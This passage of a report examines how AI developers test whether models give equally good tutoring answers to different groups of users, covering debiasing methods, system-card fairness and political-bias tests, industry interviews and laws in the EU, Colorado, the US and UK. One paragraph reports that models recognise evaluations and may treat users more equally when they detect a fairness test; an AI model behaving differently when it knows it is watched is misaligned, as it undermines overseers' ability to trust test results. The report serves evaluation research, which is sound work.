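| Ambiguous questions | −10% | −73% |
| Refusing harmful requests | +32% | −57% |

The instruction increased differences in refusals. Its one large success was on exam questions, and almost all of it came from one model, gpt-oss-20B. Removing irrelevant terms did not lower quality in Llama 3.3 70B, the model the researchers checked. With the terms removed, its accuracy on the misconception questions was 80.5%, compared with 80.3% when the prompt contained no identity.

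Both fixes can stop a model from adapting its answers in legitimate ways. Wang and colleagues found that prompts meant to reduce bias can make models worse at recognising group differences that matter for a correct answer. Selective removal is safer but imperfect. People who checked 500 rewritten questions agreed with 98.8% of them, but one faulty rewrite removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. An optional last step adapts only the style of the finished answer. It produced different reading levels for high-school students and PhDs with little difference in accuracy.

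The method works on stated identities, so it doesn't help when the model infers a student's group from dialect or interests. In those cases, a developer can try to remove the signal inside the model. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, did this for film recommendations that models had adapted to cues about race, gender or age. It worked at least as well as telling the models to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased stereotyping. But whether they could remove the influence of one trait without affecting another depended on the model and the trait. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports a less successful attempt, in which steering models towards having "no information" about the user often made their answers mention the user's group more.

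None of these experiments tested a tutor, so the company has to check for lost adaptation itself. It can add requests that a good tutor should adapt to, such as one from a student who says she is new to quadratics, or one from a student whose profile says that a learning disability makes long comments hard to read. If 80% of answers adapted properly before the fix and only 45% do afterwards, the company has replaced one fault with another. In that case, it would be better to store the student's need ("keep comments short") instead of the student's identity.

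## What developers report when they release a model

The bias tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have published, in system cards and elsewhere, are mostly about stereotypes and political balance. None of the tests described below measures whether a model teaches algebra equally well to two groups of students.

### OpenAI's first-person fairness test

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) includes a test based on the company's earlier study of names. The user opens the conversation with "Hi, I'm Brian", the model greets Brian, and the user makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". OpenAI repeats the conversation with a name more common among women, such as Ashley. GPT-4o then judges whether the answers differ in a way that reflects a harmful stereotype.

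The test has more than 600 requests, which OpenAI chose because GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, often gave biased answers to them. OpenAI considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in typical use. If a model gave one pair of answers to each of 600 requests, and the judge found 42 stereotyped pairs and 12 reversed ones, the net rate would be (42 − 12)/600, or 5%, and the published score would be 0.5%.

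Selecting difficult requests is efficient because the judge would find almost nothing on ordinary ones. But it makes the test depend on the faults of one old model. If a new model had a net rate of 0.5% on every kind of request, it would score about 0.5% on these 600 too, and dividing by ten would give 0.05%, a tenth of the true rate. A new model could therefore seem less biased than GPT-4o mini because its stereotypes appear in different requests. Dividing by ten doesn't change the ranking, but it makes the score an uncertain estimate of what users experience.

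Chance adds further uncertainty. In the example with 42 and 12 pairs, the 95% interval for the net rate runs from about 2.6% to 7.4%, or from 0.26% to 0.74% after the division. Collecting several answers per request would narrow the interval somewhat, but OpenAI doesn't state how many it collected.

The test compares only men's and women's names. It omits the racial and ethnic groups in the original study, for which GPT-4o's judgments were less reliable. Where the name appears also matters. In this test the model has just repeated the name in a greeting, while an AI tutor would more often receive it in a stored profile, with an instruction to adapt the lesson.

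For tutoring, the most important limitation is that the judge scores stereotypes rather than answer quality. If Brian got a full derivation and Ashley got three friendly lines, the judge might label the difference a harmful stereotype, because many people associate maths with boys. If both got a derivation but Ashley's lacked one step, it would probably detect no stereotype. If Brian got the worse explanation, the judge might count the pair as a reversed stereotype, which would lower the score. So a model could get a perfect score while giving some students incomplete lessons.

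OpenAI presents the results of the fairness test in a chart. The text gives no scores, no comparison with earlier models and no threshold that a model must meet. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports results for seven models to three decimal places and comments on the bad ones. For example, it notes that the new models did worse on requests for gore, where the smallest of them scored 0.585 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.800. The description of the fairness test also refers to the wrong chart, perhaps because OpenAI copied the text from an earlier card.

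### Tests that OpenAI could adapt

OpenAI already replays real conversations before release, but it does so to predict how often a new model will break its content rules, not to compare groups of users. In this method, which it calls deployment simulation, OpenAI removes the last answer from past ChatGPT conversations and has the new model write a replacement. An automatic labeller then checks the replacements for violations. From conversations with GPT-5.5, OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers by GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three new models, would violate its harassment policy.

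To test for quality gaps this way, OpenAI would have to add different names or profiles to each conversation and replace the labeller with a judge of quality. The sample sizes it already uses would be large enough. For GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, it replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. If it asked a tenth as many tutoring questions with known answers, each under two names, it could detect a gap in accuracy of about one percentage point. This estimate assumes that the two names lead to different results on 6% of the questions, as in the example of matched questions above, and ignores variation between names within a group.

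The ChatGPT simulation leaves out conversations with images, which would be a problem for tutoring because students often photograph their homework. It also covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they may differ from other users.

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that models are less likely to recognise them as tests. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol very rarely reasoned about how it would be graded during deployment simulation, but did so much more often in some artificial tests. The same seems to be true of the newer GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 41% to 51% in deception tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, depending on how much the model reasoned. The tasks also differ, so realism may not explain the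 whole difference.

A model that recognises a fairness test may treat users named Brian and Ashley more alike than it would in ordinary use. The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking test usually did recognise it. OpenAI doesn't report whether its models recognise its name-based test.

OpenAI measures the quality of health answers with HealthBench, which scores them against lists of criteria, but it reports the results for all users together. Running the same questions with different patient profiles would turn HealthBench into a test for quality gaps, though the scoring would need care. Long answers tend to meet more criteria, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length:

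adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (L − 2,000)/500,

where L is the average length of an answer in characters. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters receive a bonus. The effect is visible in two of OpenAI's models:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 1,764 characters | 977 characters | 787 |
| Raw score | 55.6 | 47.1 | 8.5 |
| Adjusted score | 57.0 | 53.2 | 3.8 |

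If these were two groups of users instead of two models, the adjustment would remove more than half of the gap. That might be fair if the longer answers were padded, but not if the shorter ones lacked necessary details. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Sol's lower score to answers that cover fewer of the details on the list. A tester comparing groups should therefore publish both scores, as OpenAI does for its models, and check which criteria the shorter answers miss.

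### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

The GPT-6 Astra card, published on 3 September 2026, has no section on bias and no first-person fairness test, and it doesn't cite the original study of names. The appendices that OpenAI added later that month for two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and for its "dots" agents also have no bias section or first-person fairness test.

OpenAI says in the card that it retired two prompt-injection tests because recent models score near the maximum, and two biology tests because it found flaws in them or had better replacements. It doesn't explain why the fairness test is missing, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI stopped running it, replaced it, or ran it and left out the result.

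Later documents, such as OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, may include the test even though the earlier ones don't. OpenAI also revises its cards after publication. For example, it corrected Astra's HealthBench scores on 22 September after finding a mistake in the benchmark's configuration. Anyone comparing cards should record which version they used.

The Astra card comes closest to testing by user identity in its tests for users under 18. When ChatGPT knows or predicts that a user is under 18, the model follows stricter rules on sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance, self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI reports that Astra followed these rules better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories.

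This test checks that the model treats teenagers differently where it should, but not that they get equally good answers elsewhere. This matters because many students preparing for university entrance exams are 16 or 17. A cautious model might give them an incomplete explanation of human reproduction, or describe a battle too vaguely for a history student to use. OpenAI measures unnecessary refusals but doesn't report them separately for teenagers.

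A developer could check whether an under-18 setting leaves content out of answers by running the same biology and history questions with and without the setting and having teachers compare the results. The test should also include adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers, because they would receive the stricter treatment too.

### Tests of political balance

Political bias has received more detailed public reporting. Fox News reported on an internal OpenAI document, *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs*, which describes an automated test of GPT-5 and earlier models. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports that the test used 500 prompts and that bias fell by 30%. OpenAI wrote questions on about 100 topics, each in five versions worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The test checked answers for several faults, including dismissing the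 user's view, presenting only one side and refusing without good reason.

This is closer to first-person fairness than it may seem, because the slant of a question suggests the asker's politics. Such a test might detect a model that helped a conservative student less than a liberal one with an essay on taxes. But as with dialect, the tester can't be sure whether the model reacted to the user or to the wording.

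Anthropic tests its models for political even-handedness with pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and another for an essay against it. It published the method in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics. A judge model checks whether the two answers are equally thorough and engaged, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refuses. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%.

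The comparison of thoroughness would suit tutoring well. A judge could decide whether one of two explanations of the discriminant, written for different students, is more complete. But a tutoring test would have to keep the request the same and change only the student, because the two users in the political test ask for different things.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it reported that the share of unequal refusals on debated political and social topics was below 1%. Counts of refusals like this one don't measure the quality of the answers.

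### The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering

The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) covers political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ. BBQ, the multiple-choice test mentioned earlier, measures whether a model relies on stereotypes about people described in a question. A typical item might read:

- *Without enough information:* A girl and a boy took the same maths exam. Who failed?
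- *With enough information:* A girl and a boy took the same maths exam. The boy left most of it blank, and the girl answered every question correctly. Who failed?

The model can choose the girl, the boy or "not enough information". "Not enough information" is correct for the first version, and "the boy" is correct for the second. Other versions ask who did well, or reverse the roles, so that a model can't score well by always choosing the same person.

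The bias score uses only the answers that name a person. If B is the number of these answers that match the stereotype and T is their total number, the score is

s = 2B/T − 1.

The score s is 1 if every such answer matches the stereotype, −1 if none do, and 0 if half do. For questions without enough information, testers multiply s by the share of wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 960 of 1,000 such questions right, and 30 of its 40 wrong answers match the stereotype. Then s is 2 × 30/40 − 1 = 0.5, and the final score is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2%.

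A low bias score doesn't mean the model is useful. A model that always chose "not enough information" would show no bias on questions that lack the information needed to answer them, but it would get every question that includes that information wrong. Developers therefore need to report accuracy on both kinds of question alongside the bias scores. Opposite biases can also cancel out to give an average score near zero, for instance if a model favours a stereotype about age and goes against one about gender, so results for each group are more informative than the average.

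BBQ tests third-person fairness, because the girl and the boy are characters in the question and the user has no identity. A model could answer every item correctly and still leave the discriminant out of the explanation it gives Jamal.

Anthropic's multilingual scores are a partial check on whether answer quality differs between users. If a model answers the same exam questions less accurately in Hindi than in English, students who write in Hindi get worse service. But an average over many languages can hide a low score in one of them, and the scores don't show whether two students who both write in English get equally good answers.

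### How the published tests compare

The table lists the tests described above that vary or depend on a group. The signal concerns the user in the first three rows and the content of the request in the others.

| Developer, document and date | Groups | Signal | What the test measures | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 card, July 2026 | Men and women | Name in the user's greeting | Harmful stereotypes | A chart, without figures in the text |
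| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card, September 2026 | Users under 18 | Known or predicted age | Compliance with stricter safety rules | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories |
| OpenAI, political bias test of GPT-5, 2025 | Liberal and conservative users | Slant of the question | Objectivity | 30% less bias than earlier models |
| Anthropic, political even-handedness test, November 2025 | Opposing political sides | The view that the request supports | Equal help for both sides | 95% for Opus 4.1, 94% for Sonnet 4.5 |
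| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, September 2026 | People described in BBQ questions | Descriptions in the question | Reliance on stereotypes | Accuracy and bias scores |
| Meta, Llama 4 announcement, April 2025 | Opposing political sides | The view in the question | Refusals | Unequal refusals below 1% |

Only the test in the first row uses prompts that differ solely in the user's identity. The table isn't a complete survey, so Google, or Khan Academy for its tutor Khanmigo, may have published a test of this kind that isn't listed.

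### "Not reported" and "not done"

A developer may have run tests that its system card doesn't mention. Companies keep some results private on purpose. For instance, OpenAI describes part of the Astra card as a public summary of an internal report on safeguards, which contains details that could help attackers. That reason for withholding results hardly applies to a comparison of maths explanations.

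If the developer ran a test but left it out of its report, a school choosing a model can ask for the results. If the developer never ran one, the school or the company that builds its tutor has to run it. In both cases, the school has no evidence that the model treats its students equally, so it should consider the model untested for this when making its decision.

A developer can also publish a test but describe it too vaguely for others to use. A school would need to know which groups and requests the developer compared, how it signalled identity, how many answers it collected, and how large the biggest gap in quality could be. For the exam-preparation tutor, one line of a card could read: "Explanations, Black and white names, 30 requests, 5 names per group, 5 answers each: required steps present in 91% and 90% of answers, 90% interval for the gap −1.6 to 3.6 points, limit 2 points, not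 met." From these invented figures, a reader could see that the observed gap is small but that the model did not pass, because the test was too imprecise to rule out a gap above the limit.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (November 2025) examined reporting across the industry, using 186 reports that developers published at release and 183 later sources. Its subject is broader than first-person fairness and includes bias, privacy, environmental impacts and working conditions. The researchers found that developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and that their reporting on bias had declined over time. Academic researchers, non-profits and other outsiders covered bias and performance differences between groups more widely and rigorously.

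The two totals count the documents that the researchers examined, and one document may contain many tests or none, so the totals don't show that developers and outsiders test equally often. The decline is in what developers publish. They may have run fewer bias tests, or run as many as before and published fewer results.

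## Why these tests are often missing before release

Developers rarely explain why they leave a test out. OpenAI explained why it dropped four other tests from its GPT-6 Astra card, but not why the fairness test was missing. Most of what outsiders know about developers' reasons therefore comes from anonymous interviews. Other explanations are based on the text of laws, and some are only inferences.

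### What people who build and test models say

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, interviewed ten people in September and October 2025 about why developers publish so little on bias, privacy and other social effects. The bluntest interviewee, who works on model design at an American company, said that companies consider bias to some extent, but that it is "not a priority right now" and, in the current political climate, "something we downplay". The same person said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

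A university evaluator said that companies concentrate on toxic content because it is in their risk models, whereas bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to their reputation. This account fits quality gaps well, because a single insulting answer can embarrass a company once somebody posts it, while a tester has to compare many explanations of the discriminant to notice that one is weaker. Other interviewees mentioned a shortage of research staff and a lack of meaningful tests to run.

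These interviews are the best direct evidence available, but they are limited. Only five of the ten participants worked at for-profit companies, and the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals. Under the interview guide, interviewers were supposed to show charts of the reporting trends before asking about causes, which may have encouraged participants to find reasons for a decline. The questions covered social impacts in general, so nobody explained why a company had not compared its model's answers to different groups of users.

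The study's own figures also show that politics can't be the whole explanation. Reuel and colleagues scored the detail of bias reporting at release from 0 to 3. The quarterly average had already fallen to 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024, before Donald Trump's re-election, and had risen to 1.09 a year later. The mix of companies releasing models changes from quarter to quarter, so these averages don't refute the interviewee's account.

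### What education companies say

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2025), in *Don't Forget the Teachers*, interviewed staff at six education technology providers between November 2023 and February 2024. Half the providers were non-profits, and each product had at least 10,000 active student users. One provider collected data from students to check that its tool was equally helpful to different demographic groups. Two others limited their access to student data because they feared seeming "creepy". The first provider's check shows that such testing is possible, but it took place after release, with real users.

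All six providers tried to prevent biased content, but they were generally less sure how to do this than how to block toxic content. Two instructed their models to avoid biased responses, which had mixed results in the experiments on stated identities described above. Fear of publicity again led providers to focus on visible harms. One provider's representative said, "I only need one student or one teacher to tweet" about something very inappropriate that the product had told a student.

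Harvey and colleagues recruited the providers mainly through a research consortium, so these six were probably more interested in evaluation than most. The interviews are also nearly three years old, and such products were new then.

### Practical obstacles

A general model has more uses than any developer can test, so it is unreasonable to expect complete coverage. But that doesn't explain the absence of a test for homework help, a use that OpenAI advertises and can find in its own logs.

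Both sets of interviews support the idea that these tests are often missing because there is no agreed measure of quality. The university evaluator told Reuel and colleagues that bias depends heavily on context and that no evaluations exist for it. Almost every education provider wanted to measure whether its tool helped students learn, but the providers had no common way to do so. Some collected ratings, others ran small pilots, and one planned to compare the results of students using its chatbot with those of students using an older, static version.

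A developer can count the steps a model's answers leave out, or the student mistakes they miss, without a complete theory of good teaching. People find it harder to agree on when an answer should adapt to the student. A company can settle that for its own product by writing down, before the test, which differences it would accept.

Companies also lack demographic data, partly by choice and partly for legal reasons. European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion and health. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* loosened this restriction by amending the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Developers and deployers of any AI system may now process such data to find and correct certain biases, if this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must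 also protect the data, delete it afterwards and keep it from other parties. The last condition could make it hard for a tutoring company to share students' ethnicity with the developer of its model.

A shortage of demographic data matters little for matched prompts, because the tester invents the students, such as Greg and Jamal. A company needs real demographic data only to find out whether real students from different groups get equally good lessons. The shortage therefore helps explain why checks after release are missing, but it is a weak reason to skip a matched test before release.

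The interviews support a shortage of staff, but they contain no figures on what a fairness test costs. The test plan for the exam-preparation tutor allows a rough estimate. Suppose that generating and scoring each answer takes 4,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) at an average price of $5 per million. The plan's 22,200 answers then cost about $440. People cost more:

| Work | Hours |
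|---|---|
| Writing 120 requests and listing what a good answer needs | 60 |
| Rewriting the requests in other varieties of English | 40 |
| Comparing 300 pairs of answers by hand | 25 |
| Total | 125 |

Harvey and colleagues paid educators the equivalent of $50 to $100 an hour. At those rates, 125 hours would cost between $6,250 and $12,500. The hours and prices are assumptions, and showing that a gap is very small would take many more questions. But even running a test of this size for each of the 66 common tasks in OpenAI's study of names would cost less than a million dollars. OpenAI could afford that, though a small company might not be able to.

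Short release cycles are a burden for deployers. One education provider described repeatedly testing its prompts and safeguards in case a change to the underlying model had altered the results. Release dates may also crowd out developers' fairness tests, but this is an inference. OpenAI published cards for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 between July and November 2026, which leaves little time for new experiments. Yet OpenAI found time on the same schedule to replay more than 54,000 coding tasks. A fairness test also takes less work after its first run, because the company can reuse the requests and the lists of steps. In the example above, a repeat would take 25 hours of teachers' time instead of 125.

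### Who should do the testing

Another proposed reason is that developers and deployers each leave the testing to the other. The developer argues that only the tutoring company knows the students and the syllabus, and the tutoring company assumes that a famous model has already passed such tests. Raman and colleagues warn that the two may shift responsibility to each other when nobody can see who builds on which model. This is plausible, but it is more an inference than an observation. No deployer in the published interview excerpts says it relied on a developer's fairness tests, and the provider that kept retesting its prompts clearly did not take the model's behaviour for granted.

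Raman and colleagues propose a division of duties. The last column applies it to a tutor.

| Duty | Who has it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Study how decisions in training affect differences between groups | Developer | Measure gaps in explanations after each stage of training |
| Disclose who builds on the model | Developer | Give regulators or auditors a list of the tutoring products that use it |
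| Disclose how the product personalises answers | Deployer | Tell schools which parts of a student's record reach the model |
| Disclose which groups the users belong to, with privacy safeguards | Deployer | Let an auditor compare results by first language |
| Evaluate the product before and after launch | Deployer | Run matched prompts first, then check samples of real lessons |

Raman and colleagues argue that a developer that can't afford the research should disclose more so that outsiders can do it. They would also require less of small deployers than of large ones, because heavy duties could drive small companies out of the market and leave it to the largest.

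One objection to regulators setting numerical limits on performance gaps for general-purpose models is that nobody knows in advance what people will use such a model for. This objection is much weaker for a finished tutoring product. Its maker knows the exam, the students' ages and what a good answer contains, so it can set its own limit for the product.

The proposal seems to require too little of developers for common uses such as homework. As Raman and colleagues themselves point out, a person can encounter the same flaw in different products that share a model, so a student might encounter it in software for tutoring, essay marking and college advice.

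A small tutoring company would still have to test its finished tutor. But if the developer published its requests and scoring lists, the company could run them with its own instructions and save most of the teachers' time.

### What the law requires

The interviewee's remark that evaluations run "if regulation forces us" implies that legal duties affect what companies test. Many of the new duties for developers of the most advanced models concern catastrophes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A tutor that leaves out steps for some students falls far below that threshold, however many students it serves. Raman and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for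 general-purpose models gives priority to serious incidents over the combined effects of many biased answers. It is reasonable to infer that such rules draw staff away from fairness testing, but this is only an inference.

#### The European Union

The AI Act comes closest to requiring tests of AI tutors. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that decide on admission, assess what level of education someone should receive, or evaluate learning outcomes at an educational institution, even if the evaluation is only used to steer the student's learning. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) stresses that not every AI system in education is high-risk. A school's tutor that marks answers and chooses the next lesson probably is, but one that only explains algebra on request, or that families buy for use at home, may not be.

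Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must test it against measures and thresholds set in advance before putting it on the market, and must examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The company that sells an AI tutor under its own name is normally the provider and the school is the deployer, so these duties fall on the tutoring company rather than the developer of the underlying model. The Act doesn't require tests with matched prompts or set a maximum gap in answer quality between groups.

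These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The July amendment moved the date for education to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Whether AI tutors remain exempt will largely depend on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. The new permission to use sensitive data already applies but, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes, it doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias.

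#### Colorado

Colorado moved further away from requiring tests. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before the act took effect, the state replaced it with SB 26-189. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law eliminates that duty. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that the new law drops the annual impact assessments but keeps disclosure and record-keeping requirements, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

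The new law applies to automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions". A Taiwanese news report, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), lists education among the fields covered. The law would probably cover a tool that ranks college applicants but not one that explains quadratic equations, because an explanation isn't a decision about the student. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain it within 30 days and tell the person how to request a human review.

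Developers must tell deployers about a tool's known limitations. Without a duty to test, this rule could discourage testing, since a company that never compares groups has no known gap to disclose. According to 葉, the law divides liability in state discrimination cases between developers and deployers according to their fault, and developers are liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that contracts can't make one party cover the other's violations.

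Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. When the state passed it, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the January date. California's privacy rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027.

Businesses continue to object to the cost and timing of compliance. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. He also complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. The state had answered earlier requests for more time by promising only to focus on "egregious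 and intentional violations" at first.

#### United States federal policy

Two presidential orders from 2025 weakened the incentive to look for gaps. One, issued in April, made it federal policy to restrict liability for disparate impact, which arises when a neutral practice harms one group more than another without intent to discriminate. An AI tutor that misunderstands African American English would be a typical example. Intentional discrimination remains illegal. Since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, private individuals have been unable to sue schools over racial disparate impact under the main civil rights law on federal funding, so enforcement depended on the federal agencies that the April order directed to scale it back.

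The July order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It doesn't forbid companies to test for fairness, and a test of whether two students get the same steps in a proof is hard to call ideological. The order may still make companies wary of anything with "bias" in its name. The interviewee's remark about the political climate supports this, but the published excerpt doesn't mention the order.

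#### The United Kingdom

The Department for Education published safety expectations for generative AI products in schools in January 2025 and revised them as product safety standards a year later. Under the standards, suppliers should test with a diverse and realistic range of users, and should test new versions before release. A supplier could do this without comparing answer quality between groups. The standards are guidance, so whether suppliers follow them depends mostly on whether schools insist on it. State schools have a reason to insist, because equality law requires them to consider how their decisions affect different groups.

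The table shows who has to test what, as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who it binds | Testing it requires | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk education uses | Companies that sell such systems | Tests against preset thresholds and checks of data for bias | 2 December 2027, with exemptions for older systems |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of tools for consequential decisions | No fairness test | 1 January 2027 |
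| California SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Assessment of catastrophic risk | 1 January 2026 |
| Federal order on "woke AI" | Federal agencies that buy language models | No comparison of answer quality between users | July 2025 |
| UK product safety standards | Nobody; guidance for suppliers and schools | Advice to test with diverse users and before new versions | January 2025, revised January 2026 |

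None of these rules requires a developer to compare tutoring answers for matched users before it releases a general model.

### The case for giving these tests a lower priority

A developer could have good reasons to prioritize other work. OpenAI's study found almost no difference in average quality between users with different names, and the recent tests of names in pain treatment and in decisions about jobs, loans and emergencies found no clear gap after correction. Someone who has read only those results could reasonably conclude that another test of names in general chat would find little difference.

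That conclusion doesn't extend to other signals and uses. GPT-5.5 made about a third more mistakes on questions in African American English, and four recent models recommended higher salaries to men when names came with pronouns. OpenAI's average could also hide a gap confined to maths explanations. The evidence therefore supports keeping the tests but moving effort from names to dialect, stated profiles and individual tasks.

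Other harms may also be more serious. The review by Delikoura and colleagues lists bias as one of seven kinds of risk that come from the models themselves; others include invented facts and loss of privacy. It also lists risks from students' use of the models, such as over-reliance and weaker independent learning. Teachers seem to worry more about learning than about bias. Of the 23 educators whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed, 15 raised the danger to students' learning without prompting. The first 17 didn't mention toxic or biased content until the interviewer asked, and only eight of the 23 expressed a higher level of concern about it.

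This is a serious argument, and a company that has never checked whether its tutor teaches correct maths should do that first. But teachers can't easily notice a quality gap between groups, because each answer may look fine by itself. They were also relatively calm about bias because they could step in, and they worried more about situations where they couldn't, such as when students use a tutor at home.

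A company can also look for unequal treatment within the tests it already runs for more serious problems, which makes the choice between the two less stark. For example, if it checks how often its AI tutor gives away answers that students should work out themselves, it can repeat the check with different student profiles. If the tutor does this more often for one group, students in that group are at greater risk of relying on it too much.

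Finally, real users reveal needs and problems that nobody predicted, so a company could argue that tests on real traffic after release are better. Raman and colleagues call for testing at both stages, because without a test before release, users are the first to find a fault. They also note that incident reporting systems miss subtle, widespread problems. For example, a student who never learns that a step was missing will not report it.

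Some results come out only after release, when they are less useful. In data from Reuel and colleagues, 13% of the evaluation results that developers reported on their own models came out after release, and these tended to be more thorough than the earlier ones. The developer's fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after the model did.

Differences in how a model answers real users can also be hard to interpret, however much data a company collects. If a model tutors two students, Greg and Jamal, differently, that may be good tutoring, because they ask different questions and make different mistakes. A company can avoid this problem before release by replaying real requests from old conversations and changing only the user's profile.

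### What tools, rules and buyers could change

Better tools would remove most of the practical obstacles. Public sets of tutoring requests, with lists of required steps and known mistakes, would spare each company the most expensive part of the work. A judge model checked against teachers' judgments would speed up testing of each new version. Several people interviewed by Reuel and colleagues asked for such help, including standard frameworks and reporting templates. Tools would help least with disagreements about which adaptations are legitimate, because settling them requires deciding what students are owed.

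Tools that make fairness tests cheaper would do little to change companies' incentives. A company that runs only the tests that affect sales or that the law requires will still give fairness tests the lowest priority. Publishing a gap in answer quality can also hurt a company more than never looking for one. Reuel and colleagues suggest legal protection for developers who report problems in good faith, which would reduce that risk. A rule could go further and require developers to compare answer quality between groups for the uses they advertise, such as homework help, while requiring less of small deployers. One of the non-profit interviewees thought that better reporting would require legislation, and an academic warned against letting companies write the standards.

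A buyer can act sooner than a legislature, because the interviewee named product adoption as one of the things that make evaluations happen. One educator told Harvey and colleagues that every outside vendor at the school has to sign a data privacy agreement. A school district could use a similar agreement to require that the vendor test its tutor with matched prompts before launch and after each change of model, and share the results for each group. The vendor would then have a commercial reason to ask for the model developer's own test results.

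Not every school has enough influence to negotiate for test results. Several educators worried that wealthier districts can pay for tools that others can't afford, and many educators already spend their own time vetting products. Harvey and colleagues recommend that regulators publish independent reviews in a searchable list. If those reviews compared groups of students, a small school could use the results without negotiating for them.
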